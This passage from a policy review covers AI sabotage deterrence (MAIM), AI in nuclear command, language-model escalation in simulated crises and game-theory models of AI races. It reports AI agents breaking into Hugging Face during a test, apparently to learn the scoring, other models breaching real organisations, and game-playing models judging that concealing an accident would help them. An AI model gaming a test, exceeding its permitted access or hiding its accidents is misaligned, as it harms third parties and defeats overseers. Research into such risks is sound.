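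The power grid is an easier case than AI research because a blackout is obvious to everyone. A recursion would take place inside a company's computers, and the two governments might disagree about whether it had happened. Sabotage can also serve as a message only if the rival can distinguish it from the start of a larger attack.

### Would sabotage change the leader's mind?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work as reliably as nuclear retaliation, because the victim could rebuild or disperse its data centres. Developers who discover interference with a training run can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, even missile strikes did not stop AI development.

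Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also object that the threat of sabotage may give a state little incentive to stop. The state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up under threat or carries on and suffers successful sabotage. If the losses are equal, it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

This objection is weaker if a state that holds back can keep a valuable AI industry. Suppose that its ordinary AI programme is worth *V*, that superintelligence would add *G*, and that sabotage would destroy everything with probability *s*. Holding back is worth *V*, and racing is worth (1 − *s*)(*V* + *G*) on average. Holding back is better if

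*s* > *G*/(*V* + *G*).

To deter the state, sabotage must succeed more than half the time if superintelligence would add as much as the ordinary programme is worth, and more than 90 per cent of the time if it would add nine times as much. A narrow red line helps, because a state can respect it and still keep most of its AI industry. But Hendrycks and his co-authors describe superintelligence as a route to total dominance, which makes *G* very large and the required success rate very high.

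The other side could compensate for unreliable sabotage by threatening additional harm. If *G* is nine times *V*, and racing would also bring punishment equal to a loss of four times *V*, the required success rate falls from 90 to 50 per cent. Abecassis expects MAIM to require such threats. MAIM would then involve attacks on targets outside the AI programme, with a much greater danger of uncontrolled escalation.

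Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics underrate sabotage. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take money and time away from research, so the threat would slow even a state that pressed on despite it. They add that a state which hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions.

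The argument about delay is persuasive if the two governments use the time to negotiate. The argument about intentions is less persuasive, since a government might harden its data centres simply because its rivals had threatened to sabotage them. If the rivals took this defensive step as proof of aggression, that would be an example of the security dilemma.

### Would sabotage lead to war?

Rehman and colleagues, cited by Mazarr, fear that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would study the other's research with deep suspicion and stand ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

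Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation could deter the sabotage itself. They write that the United States, in its 2018 nuclear posture review, said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. This complicates the argument about the power grid, because the vague American threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as effective deterrence would also discourage China from disabling American data centres. China might believe the threat and sabotage nothing, in which case MAIM would fail, or wrongly dismiss it and carry out sabotage that could start a nuclear exchange.

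Rehman and colleagues also describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is the bid for dominance that is unilateral and coercive, that a rival could reasonably consider it an act of war, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They expect conflict over superintelligence to escalate unless states cooperate. They warn that a country such as Russia might choose preventive war if it had no way to disrupt or steal a rival's AI.

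Even if sabotage is justified, its victim may not agree. An American president who thought of AI research as ordinary business would see a Chinese attack on it as unprovoked, and would decide how to respond on that basis.

Whether MAIM makes a nuclear exchange more or less likely therefore depends on what governments would do without it. Agreed steps and remote data centres would probably reduce the risk if governments already intended to sabotage each other. Otherwise, adopting MAIM would probably increase it, because research would become grounds for an attack. In Mazarr's reading of current American and Chinese opinion, neither government sees a decisive defeat approaching, which suggests that they are closer to having no intention of sabotage, though a sudden breakthrough could change that.

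### Denial, punishment and reassurance

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers how a state might prevent attacks on its own AI programme. The state can make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish the attacker, or make peace more attractive.

Denial is the attempt to make attacks fail by defending, hiding and duplicating the important parts of the programme. The state pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can still look for whatever the state left unprotected. Even good defences may not discourage very cheap attacks, such as some cyberattacks, because a tiny chance of success can make them worth trying.

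Resilient data centres don't threaten any state's nuclear forces, so denial of this kind should usually reduce the chance of a nuclear exchange. It could backfire, however, if it stopped cyberattacks but left a desperate rival with missiles as its only option. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want the very strongest cybersecurity. Mueller also counts strikes against the would-be attacker's weapons as a form of protection, but warns that they could trigger a major war.

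Threatening punishment may be cheaper than protecting every site, but a threat to retaliate only against the attacker's AI might not be enough, because a state losing the race could be happy to see both programmes destroyed. Threats of greater harm are harder to believe, although even a small risk of nuclear use can deter. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably already discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure, but they do much less to prevent a small cyberattack that nobody can trace. The threat of nuclear retaliation also makes any large attack that does happen more dangerous, because neither side may know how much damage would make a nuclear response possible until it is too late.

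Reassurance could include sharing technology, developing some AI jointly or opening programmes to outside scrutiny. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, when leaders who saw no acceptable future in peace began a disastrous war. Reassurance deals directly with that kind of desperation and carries little risk of provoking an attack. But a country's reputation changes slowly, and either side could stop cooperating later. Shared technology might also make the rival better able to attack.

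States will probably combine the three approaches, although some measures conflict, since a programme cannot be both well protected and vulnerable enough to reassure rivals. Mueller recommends starting with steps that avoid these conflicts, such as removing obvious weak points and getting better at identifying attackers. He also wants Washington and Beijing to hold talks, and whoever is ahead to make fewer exaggerated claims about AGI's military power.

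### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build on the idea of resilience. They want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and to develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It is meant to avoid disaster however AGI arrives, rather than to win the race or slow it.

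A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it, which should lower the chance of a nuclear exchange. But this effect depends on which countermeasures the government chooses. Better protection for American submarines and command networks would not weaken China's deterrent. A large missile shield might also count as a countermeasure, but Beijing could see it as preparation for a disarming first strike.

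Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would watch foreign AI closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also prepare its infrastructure and society to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr does not expect the two countries' promises alone to overcome their distrust of each other. He relies more on each side keeping enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

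If AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, his proposal seems more likely than MAIM to reduce the chance of a nuclear exchange, because it can succeed without anyone attacking a nuclear power. It still leaves room for rivalry, since Beijing may see heavy investment as racing even if Washington regards it as keeping up.

If a sudden breakthrough in American AI were about to remove China's ability to retaliate, sturdier Chinese data centres would do little to help, and keeping a promise not to interfere would mean accepting the loss. Under MAIM, China could sabotage the American project before losing its deterrent, but it would be attacking a country that could respond with nuclear weapons.

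## AI in crises: shorter decisions, escalating models and misread incidents

A government that loses a data centre or a satellite link in a crisis has to decide whether it is facing an accident, limited sabotage or the start of a war. AI could help because it can search sensor data much faster than a team of officers. But it could also mislead the people who rely on it, or cause the incident they are trying to explain.

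### Launching, advising and filtering

An AI system could have very different jobs in a state's nuclear command and communications. It could order a launch without a human decision. It could advise on whether an attack is under way or how to respond. Or it could choose which of thousands of signals and reports reach an officer's screen.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state can keep that promise and still use AI to advise leaders and filter reports. A president who gives the order after reading a machine's summary of the evidence has full formal control, but may have no independent way to check that a reported attack is real. Filtering may be the hardest use to supervise, because an officer can argue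 with a recommendation but does not know which reports the software left out.

The Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, is the best-known precedent for automated launch, but only a partial one, because in the standard accounts a small duty crew in a deep bunker still made the final decision. Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to act quickly, since leaders who expected retaliation even if they were killed had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

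A state might also automate to make its threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. Schelling's rocking boat works the same way, since the threat is credible because the person making it doesn't fully control the outcome. An automated system can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, and a software fault could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

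### The pressure to decide faster

Suppose two rivals each need ten minutes to assess a missile warning, and one installs software that does it in two. The other now worries that its opponent could detect a threat, decide and fire while its own officers are still comparing readings, so it buys similar software. If both then act as soon as the software finishes, neither has gained an advantage, and both have lost eight minutes in which someone might have noticed a mistake.

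Horowitz expects the pressure to automate to be strongest on a state that doubts its second-strike capability. Fear that AI will expose its submarines and launchers therefore also gives a state a reason to automate, even if the fear is mistaken.

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), describe racing in *Against racing to AGI* as involving a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. An AI race would not automatically affect nuclear forces, because a laboratory can rush out a new model without the military installing it in a warning centre. But a government that believes its survival depends on being first in AI may find it hard to tell its armed forces to delay adopting it.

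The standard example of a human check on a machine comes from 26 September 1983, when Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

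Petrov's distrust of the machine helped him do his job. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement despite good reason to question it. This bias may get worse as machines improve, because officers who have never seen a system fail have no practice overruling it.

A warning system that produces fewer false alarms can still increase the risk if officers trust it more, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a system produces a convincing false alarm once every ten years, and that officers accept one in 100 of them as real. A false alarm then gets past them about once in 1,000 years. A better system produces a false alarm only once every 20 years, but officers trust it more and accept one in ten. A false alarm now gets past them about once in 200 years, five times as often as before.

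Rendall and colleagues add that AI short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively, and Petrov's thought about the number of missiles may be an example. They also cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the software before anyone uses AI near nuclear systems. Those tests would have to reproduce the time pressure of a crisis, because an officer with two minutes to decide can do little except approve what the software recommends.

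### What language models do in simulated crises

To study what advice AI might give officials in a crisis, researchers have asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to make nuclear decisions.

In an early study, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations and choose from actions ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model showed some initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally produced violent or nuclear escalation. Jensen and colleagues add that the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

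Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

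Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, a figure best read as an upper limit. It includes every game in which a side reached "Limited Nuclear Use" or any higher option, and in two of the higher options the side only threatens major cities or prepares a strategic strike as a final warning. A side that went straight to threatening cities would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons even if it fired none.

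The table gives the results for the 14 times that each model played a side.

| Model | Reached "Limited Nuclear Use" or higher | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two cases of all-out war were accidents. Payne's rules gave every nuclear-level action, including signals, a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the player intended. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. At 10 per cent per action, at least one accident is more likely than not within seven actions.

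No model chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions. The most conciliatory move they made was returning to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of their choices.

The rules of the game probably explain some of this. A side gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme its action was than its rival's, and a large enough lead won the game at once. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A player could therefore win by striking hard before its rival could answer, which a second-strike capability is supposed to prevent. The instructions also encouraged escalation. Players in one scenario read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and players in another read that allies would defect from a leader who backed down.

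Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2, which lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached "Limited Nuclear Use" in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne suspects that training made the model restrained by default, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this restraint. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, and the deadline games included the most alarming scenarios, such as an imminent first strike.

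Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use when they asked models for single decisions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how the scenario was worded. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

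The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Payne's 95 per cent is a share of whole games and the 2 per cent is a share of single answers. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. Reaching 95 per cent would require a chance of about 9 per cent per decision. Payne's rules, and the threats he counted, could explain much of the remaining difference. An adviser that rarely recommends nuclear use can still be dangerous if a leader consults it dozens of times in a crisis.

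The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. The average rate of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, since nuclear-armed states differ in how early they threaten to use their weapons. Adding sentences that described a threat to national survival and mentioned a strategic strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about four points for two others.

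*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario without deterrence. The models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching always guaranteed victory. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English-language runs even when its side was already winning comfortably. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when its side was winning or the sides were level, but launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing.

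The language a model reasoned in made a surprising difference. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English should have changed nothing, but it more than doubled the original rate. Restraint that depends so much on wording seems a poor safeguard for a military system, because its designers may change the wording for unrelated reasons.

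### What the games can show about governments

These results matter most for governments that might consult such models. They are much weaker evidence of what leaders would do on their own. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly does not claim that models' behaviour directly mirrors that of human decision-makers or states.

Few studies compare models with people. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis, in a game that Jensen and colleagues describe as having no nuclear options. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the people, but Touchent quotes a weaker claim from the study, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend on the scenario. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so their figures cannot show whether models threaten nuclear use more often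 than generals would.

Payne offers two explanations for why his models crossed the nuclear threshold so readily when no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or human restraint may be weaker than it looks, because the record covers only 80 years and owes something to luck. His games cannot show which is right. Because of how the games were scored, a third possible explanation is that the models were playing to win.

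Multiple-choice questions can also make models look less cooperative than they are. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. Each time, they proposed conditional cooperation, a category that would include most real diplomacy.

### When an AI incident looks like an attack

AI could also cause the event that a government has to interpret. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that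 its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

In another case, Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu news agency reported. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government sites over the summer. None of these incidents is publicly known to have involved nuclear systems.

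The delay is still worrying, because OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents, and the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. If agents from an American laboratory entered a Chinese military network during a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing would see a skilled and coordinated intrusion from American servers. Washington would deny ordering the attack, but it would do the same if it had ordered it. The company might not yet know what its agents had done. If that network carried warnings or orders for nuclear forces, Chinese officers might conclude that the United States was preparing a disarming first strike.

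The same evidence is more alarming in a crisis. Suppose an intrusion has features that are twice as common in intrusions ordered by a government as in those caused by an AI agent going astray. An official who initially saw a 5 per cent chance that a government was responsible should raise that to about 10 per cent. One who already expected an attack, and began at 50 per cent, should raise it to about 67 per cent. Both are reasoning correctly, but the second may well recommend putting nuclear forces on alert.

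Payne's games had a simple version of this problem, because only the side that had an accident knew it was one. The models could have explained, but sometimes reasoned that the accident would be useful, for example by making them look willing to take wild risks. Governments may be similarly tempted. If AI incidents became common, true and false denials would both be easier to believe, and a state could disguise a deliberate attack as the work of a runaway agent.

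There are reasons not to exaggerate this route to war. States have tolerated a great deal of espionage in one another's networks, and no cyberattack has led to a nuclear exchange. Officials usually have time to investigate. Laboratories could also keep records that let them identify their own agents within hours, and their government could use a hotline to explain the incident to the other side. The danger is greatest if an incident affects warning or command systems when both sides already expect to fight, and it increases as more agents work with less supervision.

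### How AI could make crises safer

AI might instead help governments avoid mistakes. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could supply better information and might be less prone to the cognitive limits and emotions that distort human decisions. Even much less advanced software could compare satellite and radar readings and flag a warning that appeared in only one of them.

AI could also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need ten minutes to assess the warning and sending out launch orders takes another ten, the leader has ten minutes to decide. Software that cuts the assessment to two minutes gives the leader 18, which might be enough to telephone the rival or wait for another sensor to confirm the attack. In the earlier example, both sides lost eight minutes because of the same software. Whether it makes a crisis safer depends on how governments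 use the time it saves, and a government that fears being slower than its rival is likely to use it to fire sooner.

It is harder to know whether the advice would be good enough. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train a warning system on, so developers would have to rely on tests and simulations. Rendall and colleagues cite Payne's earlier argument that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

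Some results from Payne's games are encouraging. In the scenario where players were urged to strike first, Claude began one game by returning to its pre-crisis positions, on the grounds that the intelligence it had was only moderately reliable. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute that tested alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The models were also fairly good at forecasting. About two-thirds of Claude's forecasts came close to what its opponent did, and only 6 per cent were severe underestimates.

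But some of the errors came when accuracy mattered most. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2's move that turn ended in all-out nuclear war. An AI adviser that is right for most of a crisis could earn officials' trust and then be wrong at the end, which could be worse than having an adviser they never trusted.

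One possible compromise is to let AI flag a warning as doubtful but never issue one. Its mistakes would then lead a government to wait when it should have acted. A state with a secure second-strike capability can accept that risk because it can still retaliate after the warheads land, but a state that fears losing its deterrent in a first strike may feel that it cannot wait.

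## The game theory of racing when nuclear war is a possible outcome

A government that fears an accidental war could slow its AI programme and spend longer testing what it builds. But if its rival kept racing, the government might fall behind without making war much less likely. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when this prospect is enough to keep both sides racing.

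### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race to AGI or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that states should race, and they use the payoffs below to describe it. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
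| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but would both do better if both kept quiet.

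The result depends only on the order of the four payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against giving much weight to the numbers themselves. They then revise the table in three steps. The first lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability. This makes the race worse for everyone but changes nobody's best choice, since 1 is still more than the 0 for holding back while the rival races. The second lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. Racing then does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against one that races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer dominant.

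The last step changes the game by raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Racing then becomes the best reply only to a rival that races. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race a trust dilemma.

In these tables, the added danger lowers only the payoff when both countries race. But a war could also start when one country races alone, and the country that held back would suffer too.

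### Adding the risk of war

This illustration uses invented numbers for the risk of war. A nuclear exchange lowers each side's payoff by 20, five times the difference between winning the race and losing it. Compared with mutual restraint, the probability of an exchange rises by *u* if one side races and by *q* if both do. Much of *u* is the chance that the side that held back attacks its rival's AI programme.

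| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | −20*u*, 4 − 20*u* |
| **United States races** | 4 − 20*u*, −20*u* | 2 − 20*q*, 2 − 20*q* |

If the rival holds back, racing is worth 4 − 20*u* and restraint is worth 3, so restraint is better when *u* exceeds 0.05. If the rival races, racing is worth 2 − 20*q* and restraint is worth −20*u*, so restraint is better only when *q* exceeds *u* by more than 0.1. A country that holds back alone reduces the risk of nuclear war from *q* to *u* but does not eliminate it.

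These two thresholds produce four different games. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side in all of them.

| *u* | *q* | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 3.6 | −0.4 | −1 | Chicken |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.4 | −1.6 | −2 | Restraint dominant |

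In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides race despite a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. The risk makes both worse off, but racing is still each side's best choice.

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare. It has two Nash equilibria, both sides holding back and both racing, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Both do better if both hold back, but with the values in the table, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 77 per cent likely to do the same. If *u* and *q* were both 0.20, that threshold would fall to 40 per cent. A greater shared danger makes restraint easier, but each side still needs some trust in the other.

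In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A state in this game does best by racing if its rival holds back, and by holding back if its rival races. Each therefore has a reason to make its decision to race look irreversible, for example by spending so much on data centres that it could hardly turn back. This is brinkmanship again, and if both sides try it, both get their worst outcome. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random whether to race. With these values, each would race half the time, and the overall risk of war would be nearly 5 per cent, more than double the risk in the prisoner's dilemma.

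Only in the last game do both sides hold back without needing trust, threats or an agreement.

The thresholds depend on how bad war is compared with losing the race. If the harm from war is set at 100 instead of 20, racing is no longer the best reply to restraint when *u* exceeds 1 per cent, or to racing when *q* exceeds *u* by more than 2 percentage points. If a government thinks war is no worse than losing a race it could have won, the harm is 4, and the thresholds rise to 25 per cent and 50 percentage points. Because the true values are unknown, nobody can say with confidence which game the two countries are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

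If *u* and *q* are equal, the harm a nuclear war would do does not affect a government's best reply to a racing rival. The government gains 2 by racing, whether that harm is 20 or 2,000. Much of the published disagreement about AI races concerns this case.

### How a close race reduces safety

So far each state has had only two options, but in practice it can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can give up safety for speed. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Surprisingly, it can also grow when the teams know more about each other's progress.

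In a simplified version with two teams, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. One team is ahead by *d*, on a scale where cutting safety from 1 to 0 makes up a gap of 1. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*. That is worth doing if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader can protect its lead only by keeping *s* no higher than *d*/*e*.

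Suppose the lead is 0.3. If each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If losing safely is worth half as much as winning (*e* = 0.5), the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. Teams have the strongest reason to reduce safety when they discover that they are almost tied.

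The disaster in this model comes from unsafe AI, but the same competitive pressure could shorten the tests a government runs before installing software in a missile-warning centre. Transparency between rivals also calls for caution, because better information reassures a state that is comfortably ahead but may frighten one that learns it is about to be overtaken.

### RAND's models

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and RAND has now applied it to AGI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out that the model by Armstrong and his co-authors leaves out the incentives behind a country's decision to invest. In their own model, two countries each choose either to proceed at a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less priority to reducing risk.

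Exactly one country develops AGI. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, which is smaller. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers. The first country's expected payoffs are:

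| | Second country: baseline | Second country: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **First country: baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **First country: accelerated** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

Accelerating while the other country does not improves the odds of finishing first, and the improvement is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

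(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if *c* is larger.

With invented values of 10 for *A*, 2 for *B* and 0.25 for *x*, the improvement is worth 2. If *c* is 1, a country gets 6 if neither accelerates, 7 if only it does, 5 if both do and 3 if only its rival does. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate. If *c* is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes stable.

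Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because, in their model, it would require, among other things, that the slower country be more likely to finish first. But this requirement follows from treating *c* as the same whether one country accelerates or both do (equal *u* and *q*), an assumption they list among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that *c* were 1 when one country accelerated and 4 when both did. Mutual acceleration would then be worth 2, less than the 3 a country would get by holding back while its rival accelerated. This would be a game of chicken even if the slower country were not more likely to finish first.

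In the RAND model, the harm from racing occurs only when AGI arrives. That timing fits an AI that escapes control better than it fits a nuclear war, which a preventive attack could start years earlier. The race might then have no winner.

#### Repeated choices

In practice, governments can change their plans as they see what their rivals do. If two players know they will play a prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, each should betray the other in the last round. Since both expect this, each should also betray the other in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If they don't know when the game will end, they can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish betrayal. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game, and nobody knows when it will arrive.

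In the repeated version of the model, each round has probability *p* of passing without AGI arriving. Until it arrives, countries earn returns from ordinary AI each round: *C* each if both hold back, *D* each if both accelerate, and *F* for one that accelerates alone. If countries must keep to one pace throughout and cannot react to each other, repetition can sustain mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma only if holding back also earns more than accelerating before AGI arrives.

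A threat can do better. Suppose both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Rearranged, the condition for restraint to last is

*c* + *p*(*C* − *D*)/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side represents the losses from abandoning restraint, which are the danger from accelerated AGI and the lower returns in later rounds. The right side represents the gains, which are better odds of finishing first in this round and one round of extra returns.

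With the earlier values and *c* equal to 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is 1, *D* is 0.8 and *F* is 1.2, restraint lasts when the chance that AGI arrives in a round is below 50 per cent and collapses when it is higher. A round is roughly the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. Slow detection therefore weakens the threat of punishment, because AGI may arrive first. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires each country to be able to check what the other is doing.

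Nuclear risk could weaken this threat in another way. The punishment is to start racing too, but in the chicken example a state that does so loses 1, while one that continues to hold back loses only 0.4. Its rival may therefore guess that it will not carry out the threat. Fear of war can make restraint more attractive but also harder to enforce.

#### Sabotage and pre-emptive strikes

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, gives the United States and China more hostile options. In Root's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. He then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the competition less stable.

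The mutual sabotage resembles what supporters of MAIM predict, but in Root's model it leaves both countries worse off than cooperation would. His result for repeated play is also the opposite of Abraham and colleagues' grim-trigger result. Repeated play lets states punish cheating, but it also gives them repeated chances to attack, so it does not guarantee restraint. However, Root finds that cumulative dangers shared by both countries, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

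### The "suicide region"

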